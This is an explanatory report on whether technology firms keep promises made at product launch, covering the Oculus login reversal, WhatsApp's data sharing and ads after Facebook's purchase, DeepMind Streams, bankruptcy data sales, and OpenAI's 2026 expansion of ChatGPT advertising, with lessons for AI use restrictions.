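# Do technology firms keep the limits they promise at launch? The record and its meaning for AI use restrictions

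## What is a deployment promise, and when has one been loosened?

A deployment promise is a firm's public statement, made at or near a product's launch, that limits what the firm will use the product or its data for. Typical promises are that a service will carry no ads, that a newly bought company will not share data with its owner, that a camera will not recognize faces, or that a technology will not be used in weapons. These promises matter most while a product is new, because buyers, journalists and regulators have little other evidence of how the firm will behave.

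Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models make promises of this kind too, mostly as use restrictions, which are rules that forbid customers or the developer itself from using a model for a named purpose. A developer lists its restrictions for customers in an acceptable use policy, which OpenAI and Anthropic call a usage policy. How far a regulator should rely on such a policy depends in part on how well technology firms have kept earlier promises about advertising, face recognition and company takeovers.

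In targeted advertising, a platform records what people do online and uses the record to choose which ads each of them sees. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, gives the example of someone who visits a website about running and later sees ads for running shoes elsewhere. The advertiser need not receive the record. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) described the firm's business as selling advertisers space, not people's information, so a platform can keep a promise never to sell data while using that data for ads every day.

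Face recognition software turns an image of a face into a string of numbers, stores it as a face template, and declares a match when a new image is similar enough to pass a threshold. The ICO (2024), the UK's data protection regulator, explains that passport gates compare a traveler with one template to check a claimed identity. Searching a whole database can instead identify a stranger. A promise of "no face recognition" could rule out either use or both.

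A developer can offer an AI model through an application programming interface, or API. The model stays on the developer's computers, and customers' software sends it requests over the internet and receives the answers. When OpenAI chose this approach for its models in 2020, one reason it gave was that an API makes it easier to respond to misuse.

### Promises, forecasts, slogans and laws

A promise rules out a specific use, so an outsider can later check whether the firm kept it. Much of what firms say at launch does not do this. "We have no plans to show ads" is a forecast. It describes the firm's intention that day, and remains true even if the plans change a month later. OpenAI (2019) gave a careful forecast while releasing GPT-2, an early language model, in successively larger versions. It wrote that its "current plan" was to release the largest version within a few months, but that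 a partner's findings or malicious use of a smaller version could change that. It would be unfair to call a different outcome a broken promise. But a worried customer can easily hear a forecast as a promise, so a firm that wants to reassure people without binding itself has good reason to choose a forecast.

Slogans are even vaguer. In March 2014 Palmer Luckey, co-founder of the virtual reality company Oculus VR, told users that "nothing will change for the worse" now that Facebook was buying the company. *7 Promises Oculus Made After Getting Bought by Facebook* (Newman, 2014) collected this and other assurances for *Time*. Those words exclude no use, and no event could clearly breach them.

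Unlike a promise, a law binds even firms that promised nothing, and they cannot rewrite it. For example, the purpose limitation rule in data protection law bars a firm from reusing data for a purpose incompatible with the one it collected the data for.

### The forms a promise takes

The same words can bind a firm tightly or hardly at all, depending on where it puts them.

| Form | Example | Who can change it |
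|---|---|---|
| Policy page or public statement | A blog post, a privacy policy, an executive's answer to a question | The firm alone |
| Customer contract | Standard terms of service, or a contract that a large customer negotiates | The firm alone for most standard terms; both sides for a negotiated contract |
| Undertaking to a regulator | An assurance that a firm gives in order to settle or avoid a case | The firm, but the regulator can act if it does |
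| Court or agency order | A judgment, or a settlement that an agency can enforce | The court or agency |
| Technical limit | A design that prevents the use | Whoever controls the design, usually the firm |

A firm can change a unilateral promise by itself, whereas an outsider can enforce a binding commitment, such as a merger condition, a consent order or a negotiated contract. Standard terms of service look like binding commitments, but the firm can often change them by itself. When Facebook changed the login rules for its headsets in 2020, it said it would update its terms and privacy policy to match and send users a notice.

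Some promises are firmer than others. The Bundeskartellamt (2022), Germany's competition authority, reported that Meta, Facebook's parent company, would not combine headset data from users with a separate Meta account with data from its other services. The arrangement had exceptions and was to last only until the authority and Meta had settled what the law allowed. But it was firmer than a promise in a blog post, because a regulator with an open case was watching.

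Technical limits often restrict the customer but not the firm. Shevlane (2022) argues in *Structured Access* that a developer who wants to keep dangerous capabilities out of reach must restrict how people use a system and also stop them from getting round the restriction by modifying or reverse-engineering it. That is easier when the system runs in the cloud than when it runs on users' own machines. But a developer who controls the restrictions can also relax them. A technical limit restrains the firm itself only where the firm lacks something it would need to exceed the limit, for instance because a face template never leaves the owner's phone.

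### Five questions and four outcomes

Five questions make one promise comparable with another:

1. What exactly did the firm promise, and to whom?
2. Who could change the promise?
3. What changed, and after how long?
4. What pressure was at work?
5. Who could object, and with what power?

The wording comes first because many disputes depend on it. A promise about one product may not cover the next, and a promise to users may not extend to the developers who build on the product. Pressure here mostly means commercial pressure, which can come from the need for revenue or from rivals, investors, a new owner or a large customer, including a government that buys the product. The presence of such pressure does not show that it caused the firm's decision. Objectors differ widely in power, from customers who can complain or leave to authorities that can halt sales.

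A promise is kept if the firm still excludes the same use, and tightened if the firm now excludes more. It is loosened if the firm now allows some use that it had excluded, whether it reworded the limit, reinterpreted it or quietly stopped applying it. Dropping a promise is the extreme case of loosening, in which nothing of the limit remains. One announcement may contain several promises with different outcomes, and a firm that restores a limit has still loosened it once.

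Some promises loosen gradually, with no specific date, through function creep, the spread of a technology or dataset to uses beyond its first purpose. OVIC's *PAW 2026 Lightning Talk* (2026), a presentation by the information commissioner's office of the Australian state of Victoria, describes how this happens. An organization collects personal information for a legitimate reason, and over time a new use becomes tempting because technology has made it easier, quicker or less intrusive. AI tools add to the risk because they can link records and draw inferences that were not possible when the organization collected the data. The people concerned do not learn of the new use because the notice they received at the start does not mention it.

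"Function creep" both describes a change and criticizes it. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, found that hundreds of publications a year used the term and that none had analyzed it. He defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore contestable change in what a data-processing system properly does. Each step looks like a continuation of existing use, but together the steps change the system's function fundamentally, and people who call this function creep are demanding the debate that the small steps avoided. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) emphasizes that no one explicitly decides on the change, which makes it hard to detect or control. Creep therefore differs from an announced loosening, in which a firm rewrites its policy and critics can cite the new text and its date. If a firm's practice drifts while its policy page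 stays the same, critics may have neither, and the promise can appear kept for years.

### When a firm has good reason to loosen a promise

Changing a rule is not by itself evidence of bad faith. Firms write their first restrictions before they know how people will use the product, so some will be wrong. After about two years of offering its language models through an API, OpenAI reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. If that is right, a list of bans written at launch is likely to be too strict in some places and too lax in others, and revising it is routine.

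Safeguards can also improve. In a later submission to a US government agency, OpenAI restated its case for the API, which was that it felt safer to start with controlled access and broaden it over time. Someone who accepted that reasoning can hardly object to all later broadening. Some first rules are also too broad. A total ban on face recognition, for example, stops people from unlocking their own phones with their faces, which few of those worried about surveillance had in mind.

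The reasons for loosening a limit are often both good and profitable, so outsiders cannot tell a firm's motive from its decision. OpenAI openly listed its reasons for the API, and the first was that selling the technology would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. Outsiders can, however, check whether a firm named the new evidence, gave notice before the change took effect, and kept the parts of the limit that the evidence did not affect. A firm that does none of this may still have acted in good faith, but it has given nobody a reason to think so.

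### The Oculus login, 2014 to 2022

According to *Explaining Quest* (Rijo, 2026), Facebook announced on March 25, 2014 that it would buy Oculus for roughly $2 billion. Many customers feared that Facebook would use the headsets to collect more data for its ads, and Luckey answered them at length on Reddit.

He worded his assurance about logins in two ways. In one reply he wrote that people would "not need a Facebook account to use or develop for the Rift", the headset Oculus was then developing. In another, which appears in Road to VR's *Here's Where Facebook "Guaranteed" Users Would Never Need a Facebook Account*, he guaranteed only that they would not have to log into Facebook "every time you wanna use the Oculus Rift". The second wording allows a single login when the buyer sets up the device, which the first rules out. The first also covers developers.

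Facebook could change this promise on its own. Luckey later said, in comments quoted in UploadVR's *Palmer Luckey 'Really Believed' Oculus Wouldn't Ever Require Facebook Sign-In*, that the company had approved his assurances "in that moment and on an ongoing basis", but nothing obliged it to keep approving them. Luckey left in 2017, and the last of the Oculus founders was gone by 2019.

The reversal came on August 18, 2020, almost six and a half years after the promise. Meta announced in *A Single Way to Log Into Oculus and Unlock Social Features* (2020) that from October everyone using an Oculus device for the first time would need a Facebook account, as would every buyer of a future headset. Existing users could keep their separate Oculus accounts until January 1, 2023, after which they would lose some functions. The rule covered the Rift as well as newer models, so it broke the broad wording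 however it is read. On the same day, Oculus told developers in *Upcoming Changes to How You Log In for Development* (2020) that their login would change too.

Facebook said a single login would help people find and play with friends, and would let it apply its safety tools in virtual reality. It added that most users already logged in with Facebook, and that it would use information about what people did in the headset, such as which apps they used, to show them ads. The announcement did not mention Luckey's assurance. Commercial pressure is easy to see here, since Facebook depended on advertising, but the social features were real and it may well have wanted them for their own sake.

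Customers could complain, and did, or decline to buy, but among the objectors only the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, had legal power to act. Facebook had paused headset sales in Germany in September 2020, and in December the authority opened proceedings over the compulsory link between the headset and a Facebook account. It was investigating a possible abuse of market dominance, so the case did not depend on Luckey's promise.

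In October 2021 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told a company conference that people would be able to log in to its headsets without a personal Facebook account "within the next year". UploadVR's *Meta* (2021) gives his full comment. The company, by then called Meta, announced on July 7, 2022 that it was dropping the requirement, as Android Authority's *Zuckerberg gives up, will not require Facebook login for Oculus/Meta Quests* (2022) reported that day. The new Meta accounts went live on August 23. Users who kept their old Oculus accounts and didn't buy a newer headset never had to use Facebook.

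It is unclear what prompted the change. Meta (2022) cited feedback from headset owners, and Zuckerberg had also mentioned the firm's growing interest in workplace customers. The Bundeskartellamt presented the change as Meta's answer to its concerns. The dates fit all three explanations, and Meta made the change worldwide, not only in Germany. Facebook dropped the login promise in 2020 and Meta largely restored it in 2022, though owners must now hold a Meta account, which stores their name, email address, phone number, payment details and date of birth.

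Luckey had also promised that Oculus would not "track you, flash ads at you, or do anything invasive". Facebook began testing ads in the Oculus mobile app in May 2021, and in June it announced a test inside the headset, starting with the shooting game *Blaston*. The game's studio pulled out within days, after protests from players who had paid $9.99 for it. Today, Rijo reports, Meta keeps immersive apps free of ads and permits them only in social media apps and in two-dimensional apps that open onto an existing service such as video streaming. This loosens the promise, though the exception is defensible because a literal ban would have kept out any streaming service funded by commercials. Meta also gives app developers a ready-made audience of headset owners to reach with ads on Facebook and Instagram, which arguably conflicts with the promise not to track people, even if it doesn't conflict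 with a promise about ads in the headset.

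## Did promises to keep data separate survive a change of owner?

In February 2014, Facebook agreed to buy WhatsApp, a messaging app with no ads and hundreds of millions of users. A takeover severely tests a promise about data, because the people who made the promise may lose control of the firm and the data may be part of what the buyer is paying for.

### What WhatsApp promised

Jan Koum, a co-founder of WhatsApp, wrote on its blog in November 2009 that it would "not ever sell your personal information to anyone". In June 2012 he explained why WhatsApp, which charged users a small fee, sold no ads. He wrote that firms that sell ads have many of their engineers collect and sort personal data, whereas at WhatsApp "Your data isn't even in the picture." Two US privacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the Center for Digital Democracy (CDD), later collected these statements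 in a filing to the FTC, *Complaint, Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2016).

WhatsApp made narrower promises in its July 2012 privacy policy than on its blog. It said it would not, without consent, use phone numbers to send marketing messages or share them with "other third-party companies" for those companies' marketing. Read literally, neither promise clearly stops a parent company from using the numbers to choose which ads to show on its own website.

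Both companies made broader promises at the time of the sale. On February 19, 2014, Koum told users that "nothing" would change for them and that they could count on "absolutely no ads interrupting your communication". Five days later, Mark Zuckerberg said Facebook was "absolutely not going to change plans around WhatsApp" or how it used data. On March 17, in WhatsApp's *Setting the record straight*, Koum wrote that "Our principles will not change" and called speculation to the contrary irresponsible.

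In the same post he listed what WhatsApp did not know about its users, including their names, email addresses, birthdays, workplaces and locations. About collecting such data he wrote only that "we really have no plans to change that", which is a forecast. His list also left out phone numbers, the one thing every user had to provide and the item Facebook later used.

### The FTC's warning

In March 2014, EPIC and CDD asked the FTC to investigate Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp. On April 10, Jessica Rich, who ran the agency's consumer protection bureau, wrote to both companies. She treated WhatsApp's privacy policy and the statements made after the deal as "clear promises to consumers" that would bind Facebook as well as WhatsApp. She also read the policy broadly, as ruling out any use of people's information for advertising without their consent.

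Rich gave two legal grounds. US law bans unfair and deceptive business practices, and breaking a privacy promise can count as one. Facebook was also under a 2012 FTC order, issued after the agency accused it of breaking earlier privacy promises. Each violation of that order could cost it up to $16,000.

She left room for the companies to change their practices. They would need users' "affirmative consent" before using data WhatsApp already held in a way that materially departed from the promises. For data collected later, she only recommended letting users opt out, or at least making clear that they could stop using the app. A footnote said the letter gave her own views and not necessarily those of the commissioners, who would have to vote for any enforcement.

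### The phone numbers, 2014 to 2017

Facebook also needed approval from the European Commission, which reviews large mergers for the EU. In August 2014, Facebook told the Commission that it could not reliably match Facebook accounts with WhatsApp accounts automatically, and it repeated this when officials asked. This was a claim about what was technically possible, not a promise, but it addressed the same concern that Facebook would merge the two sets of data. The Commission approved the deal on October 3 without conditions on data like those it later imposed when Google bought the fitness-tracker maker Fitbit.

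On August 25, 2016, about 29 months after Koum's post about principles, WhatsApp announced that it would connect users' phone numbers with Facebook's systems. Facebook could then suggest friends and show "more relevant ads" to people who used both services. According to Meyer (2016) in *Fortune*, Facebook would also receive the time a person last used WhatsApp, a device identifier, and details such as the phone's operating system and screen resolution.

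WhatsApp kept some limits. It said it still would not give phone numbers to advertisers, and it ruled out third-party banner ads. Koum's 2009 promise never to sell personal information therefore survived, but Zuckerberg's assurance about how WhatsApp used data did not.

Existing users had 30 days to refuse the use of their data for ads. EPIC and CDD used images of the screens to show that refusing took some effort. The notice asked people to agree to new terms without mentioning the transfer to Facebook, and the setting for refusing was on a separate screen. Even users who found it could not stop the transfer, because Facebook would still receive their data for other purposes, such as fighting spam and improving its systems.

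The two groups complained to the FTC within days, arguing that an opt-out was not the affirmative consent Rich had called for. They had a strong case on the phone numbers WhatsApp already held, because tapping "Agree" on a screen that doesn't mention Facebook hardly seems to count as agreeing to share data with Facebook. Yet the FTC's letter had little visible effect. In January 2020 EPIC's *In re*, a running record of the dispute, still criticized the agency for leaving the use of WhatsApp data out of its proposed settlement with Facebook.

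In May 2017 the European Commission fined Facebook €110 million for giving it misleading information about the WhatsApp takeover. According to *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017), the technical means to match Facebook and WhatsApp accounts already existed in 2014, and Facebook staff knew it. The Commission called the breach "at least negligent". Facebook replied that it had acted in good faith and that the errors in its filings "were not intentional".

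The fine could have been about twice as large, Agence Europe reported, but the Commission gave Facebook credit for cooperating. It also left the merger approval in place, because its officials had found in 2014 that the merger would not harm competition even if matching were possible. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether firms keep promises, since the Commission punished Facebook for misinforming it and would have let it combine the data anyway.

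### The 2021 policy in Ireland and India

In January 2021 WhatsApp told users they had to accept a new privacy policy by February 8 to keep using the app. According to Thyagarajan's report on the Indian litigation, *WhatsApp tells Supreme Court it will implement CCI order*, the 2016 policy had let existing users refuse to share data for ads, but the new one made sharing with Facebook's other companies compulsory. WhatsApp said the change affected only messages with businesses.

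Many users moved to rival apps such as Signal and Telegram. WhatsApp postponed the deadline to May, and at the end of that month, after campaign groups in several countries protested, it withdrew its threat to penalize people who had not accepted, but it kept the policy. Leaving gave users real power, as it had not in 2016, but it only softened the way WhatsApp imposed the terms.

In September 2021 Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises WhatsApp on behalf of the EU, fined the company €225 million for not properly telling people how it used their data, including how it passed data to other Facebook companies. The investigation began in 2018, so the case concerned earlier conduct. The commission had first proposed €50 million, but regulators elsewhere in Europe made it raise the fine. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner who advises EPIC, pointed out that even the larger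 sum was 0.08% of the group's turnover, against a legal maximum of 4%.

India's competition authority went further and tried to separate the data. In November 2024, it fined Meta about 2.13 billion rupees (roughly $25 million) over the 2021 policy, holding that Meta had abused a dominant position (Competition Commission of India, *CCI imposes a monetary penalty of Rs. 213.14 crore on Meta*, 2024). It also barred WhatsApp for five years from sharing user data with other Meta companies for advertising (Storyboard18, *CCI slaps Rs 213 crore fine on Meta over WhatsApp privacy policy*, 2024).

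The appeal tribunal remarked that WhatsApp is free to use and that the five-year ban might bring down its business model. WhatsApp had once charged its users a fee, but by then it depended, in the tribunal's view, on passing on their data. In November 2025 the tribunal upheld the fine but lifted the ban. According to ThePrint, the tribunal reasoned that a blanket prohibition was unnecessary if users had a meaningful chance to opt in or out. The following month it confirmed that this choice must cover sharing for advertising.

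India's Supreme Court took up the case on February 3, 2026, and sharply criticized Meta and WhatsApp. On February 23 the companies dropped their request to suspend the tribunal's directions and said they would comply by March 16. The main appeals were still pending after that hearing. The companies were contesting the fine, and the regulator was seeking to restore the five-year ban.

### Ads arrive, and message encryption holds

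The promise of no ads lasted longer than the promise about data. Facebook planned to sell ads in WhatsApp but dropped the idea in January 2020, which EPIC attributes to growing criticism. The founders, who had made the promise, no longer ran the service by then, and EPIC says they had resigned over the broken promise on ads.

Meta announced ads on WhatsApp on June 16, 2025, more than eleven years after Koum's assurance. They appear in Status, a feature for short-lived posts that has its own tab, apart from personal chats. noyb, a European privacy group that Schrems chairs, objected in *WhatsApp is getting ads using personal data from Instagram and Facebook*, arguing that EU law requires freely given consent before a company links data across its services or uses it to target ads. On Facebook and Instagram, Meta asks Europeans who refuse such ads to pay a monthly fee, and noyb expected the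 same on WhatsApp.

In the week of the announcement, the Irish regulator said that WhatsApp would not launch ads in the EU before 2026 (Brandstätter, 2025, *WhatsApp not rolling out ads in EU until 2026*). The commissioner, Des Hogan, said his office would meet the company to discuss any issues, according to 9to5Mac. By late February 2026, WhatsApp had rewritten its terms for European users and was going ahead with the ads (Tar, 2026, *WhatsApp to press ahead with global ads rollout, including in EU*). ITdaily's *WhatsApp ads reach Europe* quotes the company as saying that ads in Status are "now available globally".

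In 2012 Koum objected to the whole business of selling ads, chiefly because of the data collection it requires, and told users that WhatsApp took no part in it. Meta has since loosened that limit, though chats still carry no ads. Meta could argue that it has kept Koum's words of February 2014, since an ad in another tab does not interrupt a conversation.

The protection of message content, however, became stronger under Facebook. Koum had traced his concern for private conversation to his childhood in the Soviet Union, where his mother avoided discussing things on the telephone. By August 2016 WhatsApp had introduced end-to-end encryption, which scrambles a message on the sender's phone so that only the recipient's phone can unscramble it. Neither WhatsApp nor Facebook can read messages sent this way. The company kept this limit while loosening others, perhaps because it can target ads without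 reading chats, using phone numbers, device details and activity on its other services.

### Did Facebook break the promise or inherit a weak one?

Facebook's best defense is that WhatsApp's promises were always open to change. WhatsApp made them in a blog and a privacy policy, both of which it could rewrite, and the 2012 policy was worded narrowly enough to allow sharing data with a parent company. WhatsApp also announced the new terms and gave existing users a month to object.

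Facebook inherited WhatsApp's promise, and Zuckerberg repeated it in his own name while the deal was under review. Rich then explained to both companies by letter how they could lawfully depart from it. Facebook broke the promise for data that WhatsApp held before August 2016, because it began using that data without the consent she had described. People who joined later did so under the new policy and had been promised nothing else. The regulators' fines were for misleading filings, poor notice and abuse of market power, not for breaking the promise itself.

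### DeepMind Streams

Sometimes a company loosens the separation between its data without a change of owner. DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought in 2014, built Streams, an app that alerts hospital staff when a patient's test results suggest acute kidney injury. The Royal Free, a London hospital group, supplied about 1.6 million patients' records. After an outcry over this in 2016, DeepMind publicly promised never to link patient data to Google accounts, products or services. There was reason to doubt the promise, because that same year Google loosened the separation it had kept between people's names and the browsing records of DoubleClick, an advertising company it had bought.

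In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google Health, a new division of Google itself. Critics called this a broken promise. DeepMind replied that the hospitals still controlled the records and decided how they could be used.

Both sides had a point, because the assurance covered several things, including Google accounts and Google products. Moving the staff does not link anyone's kidney tests to a Gmail account, so Google could keep that part of the promise. The part about products is much harder to defend, because once a Google team ran Streams, the app was for practical purposes a Google product, and it used patient data.

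DeepMind's public assurance was a unilateral promise, but the hospitals' contracts were binding. Patients had no direct say. The ICO did have power, and in 2017 it ruled that the Royal Free hospital, which was legally responsible for the data, had broken the law in how it handed over the records. The ruling did not concern the promise about Google. The pressure was also less direct than at WhatsApp. Google said it wanted to bring the app to more hospitals, which a large company could do more easily than a research laboratory.

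### Promises in bankruptcy

When a firm fails, its managers must act for its creditors, and its customer list may be one of the few things left to sell. Toysmart, an online toy shop majority-owned by Disney, closed in May 2000 and offered its customer list for sale. Many of the customers were parents who had given the shop their children's names and birthdays, and its privacy policy had promised never to share customers' information with third parties.

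The FTC sued in July. It then agreed to a settlement that let Toysmart sell the list only with the rest of the business, and only to a buyer in a related trade that would follow the same privacy policy. Many state attorneys general objected that "never" ruled out a sale on any terms. The argument became moot when no suitable buyer appeared, and in 2001 a Disney subsidiary paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed. The promise held because it was absolute and easy to read, and because public officials went to court. It also helped that the data was worth little, so Disney could afford to buy the list just to end the dispute.

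23andMe, a company that analyzes customers' DNA from saliva samples, had far more valuable data than Toysmart. When it filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, it held genetic information on about 15 million people. Unlike Toysmart, it had told customers in its privacy statement that it might sell or transfer their information in a bankruptcy, and that the statement would continue to apply to the data under a new owner.

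More than two dozen states went to court that June, arguing that 23andMe should not sell such data without each customer's explicit consent. Customers could delete their data, and several attorneys general urged them to. The drug company Regeneron had won the first auction with a bid of $256 million, but a nonprofit led by Anne Wojcicki, 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive, offered $305 million. The nonprofit completed the purchase in July, so the data passed to a new legal owner led by the person who had run the company when most customers handed it over.

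## Did limits on advertising and ad targeting hold?

WhatsApp was unusual in promising no ads at all. Firms that depend on advertising, or expect to, more often promise not to use certain data to target ads. Users can rarely check such a promise, because an ad looks the same whatever data was used to target it.

### DoubleClick and the security phone numbers

DoubleClick placed ads on other companies' websites and used cookies, small files stored in a visitor's browser, to recognize the same browser across those sites. It recorded what someone read but not who the person was. Google knew the names of its account holders, so when it agreed to buy DoubleClick in 2007, privacy groups feared that it would link those names to DoubleClick's browsing records. Google's privacy policy later ruled this out unless the user opted in.

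Google deleted that sentence in June 2016. The new wording allowed it to link people's activity on other sites with their personal information, depending on their account settings. The original promise had always allowed linking with consent, and Google asked existing account holders to agree first, so it arguably kept its promise to them. For new accounts, linking was on unless the user switched it off. The barrier had lasted about eight years after the purchase closed.

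Facebook and Twitter loosened an implied limit on their use of phone numbers. Both asked users for a number to protect their accounts, for example by texting a code at login, and then used the numbers to target ads. Advertisers uploaded their customers' phone numbers, and the platforms showed the ads to accounts with matching numbers.

Facebook's July 2019 settlement with the FTC included a $5 billion penalty and barred the company from targeting ads with phone numbers it collects for security. That practice was one charge among several, so the penalty doesn't show how much Facebook would have paid for it alone. Twitter paid $150 million in May 2022 in a case mainly about the same practice, involving phone numbers and email addresses that more than 140 million people had given it for security and similar purposes between 2013 and 2019. Like Facebook, Twitter was already under an FTC privacy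 order.

### OpenAI's promises at launch

In 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called advertising a "last resort" for the company, a remark that Storyboard18 compared with his later change of course. According to *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, he also called ads combined with AI "uniquely unsettling" that year. Neither remark was a promise, and calling ads a last resort left OpenAI free to use them. The company had a strong motive to do so, since internal documents obtained by The Information and cited in the NYU Stern article projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026.

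On January 16, 2026, OpenAI announced a US test of ads on ChatGPT's free plan and on Go, a subscription that costs $8 a month. In OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), the company set out five principles:

1. Mission alignment: advertising supports OpenAI's mission and makes AI more accessible.
2. Answer independence: ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and are separate and clearly labeled.
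3. Conversation privacy: OpenAI keeps conversations private from advertisers and never sells them users' data.
4. Choice and control: users can turn off personalization and clear the data used for ads, and there will always be a way to avoid ads.
5. Long-term value: OpenAI does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, and puts users' trust ahead of revenue.

The first and last of OpenAI's five promises are largely slogans, because outsiders can't see whether the company put trust ahead of revenue in a given decision. The other three set limits. When the test began on February 9, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) repeated the core of those three, listing what "will always remain true": independent answers, private conversations and "meaningful control" for users.

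Other limits were weaker from the start. OpenAI said it would show no ads to accounts that it knew or predicted belonged to people under 18, and none near "sensitive or regulated topics", but it promised this only for "our test". It also mentioned "guardrails to prevent narrow ads targeting" as the program grew, without defining "narrow". It described showing ads to logged-in adults, beneath the answer and "based on your current conversation", only as its plan for the start of the test.

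### Who sees the ads, and where

The table compares those two announcements with the company's help page, OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, as it stood in late October 2026.

| Limit or plan at launch | Late October 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No ads on subscriptions above Go | Unchanged | Kept |
| A free way to avoid ads, in exchange for fewer messages | Unchanged, though it also removes tools such as image generation | Kept |
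| No ads on accounts known or predicted to belong to under-18s | Unchanged for accounts | Kept, but it does not cover people without accounts |
| Ads for logged-in adults | Ads for logged-out users too | A plan that OpenAI outgrew |
| No ads near "sensitive or regulated topics" | No ads near "sensitive topics" | Loosened in wording |
| Ads beneath the answer | Also a test of ads while ChatGPT generates an image | A plan that OpenAI outgrew |
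| Most relevant ad first | Order depends on relevance and on advertisers' bids, among other factors | Loosened |

ChatGPT began showing ads to logged-out users on April 23, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade site about online advertising. This weakens the protection for children, although its wording has not changed. OpenAI identifies minors by the age they state on their accounts and a prediction based on how they use the service. It has no account to check for logged-out users, so it shows them only ads suitable for all ages. A 12-year-old without an account can therefore see ads that the same child would not see after logging in.

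In mid-August, the topic rule on OpenAI's help page covered "sensitive or regulated topics", as quoted by PPC Land (2026). By late October, OpenAI had removed "or regulated". It also accepts some advertisers from regulated fields such as health and financial services, if their ads don't appear in sensitive conversations. If OpenAI applies the new wording literally, ads could now appear with questions about mortgages, which are regulated but hardly sensitive. It may have allowed such ads earlier and only corrected the text.

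OpenAI has kept its promise of an ad-free paid plan, but the promise covers few users. Digiday's *OpenAI builds offerings on consent as it expands ChatGPT ads to Europe* cites a report that about 35 million of ChatGPT's 900 million users, roughly 4%, paid for Plus or Pro, the main ad-free plans for individuals. Go subscribers pay and still see ads, and they must switch to the free plan or a more expensive one to avoid them.

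### Which data chooses the ad

In January, OpenAI planned to use the current conversation to target ads. By February 9, 24 days after that announcement, it was also using past chats and the user's earlier interactions with ads. This broke none of OpenAI's stated principles, because the announcement had mentioned personalization that users could turn off. But the narrowest version of the system, which OpenAI described in January, never launched.

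On April 30, OpenAI rewrote its US privacy policy. PPC Land reported that the policy now said for the first time that OpenAI may receive data from advertisers, including records of what people bought. Advertisers want this so they can see whether an ad led to a sale. The January promise covers only data going from OpenAI to advertisers, so the change does not break its wording. But a user who read "never sold to advertisers" in January would not have guessed that OpenAI might learn what they had bought in a shop.

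The new policy also covered data that OpenAI sends to other companies. To advertise its own products elsewhere, OpenAI shares cookie identifiers, IP addresses and hashed email addresses or phone numbers with social networks and large advertising platforms. Hashing turns an email address into a string of characters, which hides it from companies that don't already have it. But the same address always produces the same string, so a platform that has someone's email address can hash it and recognize the person.

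OpenAI does not share conversations or uploaded files with these partners, and users can opt out. WIRED reported the default in *OpenAI Enables Marketing Cookies by Default for Free ChatGPT Users*. OpenAI again kept its literal promise, because it is the advertiser here and its partners supply the ad space. The five principles concern ads inside ChatGPT, so they did not cover this use of users' data.

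Advertisers then gained a tool much like the one at the center of the Twitter case. With "custom audiences", an advertiser uploads hashed details of its own customers, and OpenAI finds the matching ChatGPT users. The tool appeared in a limited rollout on May 14, according to PPC Land (2026). On August 18, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) listed it among features already introduced, and two weeks later OpenAI said it was helping advertisers reach customers.

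OpenAI refuses audiences with fewer than 25,000 matched users, which is presumably one of the promised guardrails. The minimum stops an advertiser from targeting a few named people, but it doesn't restrict what the people on a list have in common. A lender could still target 25,000 customers who had fallen behind on their payments. Since OpenAI never defined "narrow", nobody can show that it broke this promise, but the promise allows far more than many users would have expected in February.

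In August OpenAI changed a default setting for its advertising pixel, a piece of code that many advertisers put on their websites to report visitors' actions to the ad platform. The change can affect people who don't have ChatGPT open. With automatic matching, the pixel also collects details that visitors type into forms, hashes them and sends them to OpenAI, which can then link a purchase to an ad with more confidence. OpenAI turned this on for new pixels and told advertisers it would do the same for existing ones from August 17 unless they objected.

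The advertiser made this choice about its customers' data. OpenAI's fourth principle told users "You control how your data is used", and they still have the settings inside ChatGPT, but those settings don't control what a shop's website collects. This step narrowed the principle's scope more than any other, though its wording is unchanged.

PPC Land describes the whole sequence as rebuilding a mature search advertising platform inside a chat service. Nearly every addition either brought data into OpenAI or gave advertisers more ways to have OpenAI find people for them. The January promises mainly limit what OpenAI gives advertisers, so they do little to restrict these additions.

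### A billion dollars, and the independence of answers

The pilot's annualized revenue (recent income scaled up to a full year) passed $100 million within six weeks. By August 31, it had reached $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). PPC Land reported that OpenAI had an internal target of $2.4 billion in ad revenue for 2026 and was preparing for a public share offering, so the pressure to sell more has not eased.

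ChatGPT ads ran in nine countries in mid-August and in 89 by October 21, when OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* also reported more than 100,000 advertisers. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 83 countries, but its own figure of 63 in September plus the 26 new countries makes 89. Wider reach does not in itself loosen any promise, but it means each loosened default affects more people.

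The promise that matters most is answer independence, meaning that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, because people ask ChatGPT what to buy. OpenAI says that ads run on separate systems from the chat model, and that by default ChatGPT cannot see the ads next to its answers. None of the evidence up to late October contradicts this, but outsiders have no good way to confirm it, because a slight bias toward advertisers would be hard to distinguish from ordinary differences in recommendations.

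New ad formats may test the promise without breaking it. In September OpenAI began trying out "business-sponsored agents" with some US advertisers, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI将ChatGPT广告扩展至26个新市场，覆盖国家增至89个* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report. OpenAI had said in January that users might soon be able to ask an ad questions directly. If an advertiser's agent answers questions inside ChatGPT, users are getting advice from a seller, and the promise depends on whether they notice the label.

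Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in February, compared its course with Facebook's early advertising decisions and warned, according to PPC Land, that commercial pressure would push the company further into advertising. OpenAI's steps since then fit her prediction. But it has so far kept the core of the three firm principles, and critics who say it has already broken its promise not to sell data have not pointed to a sale.

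### Why Europe got a narrower version

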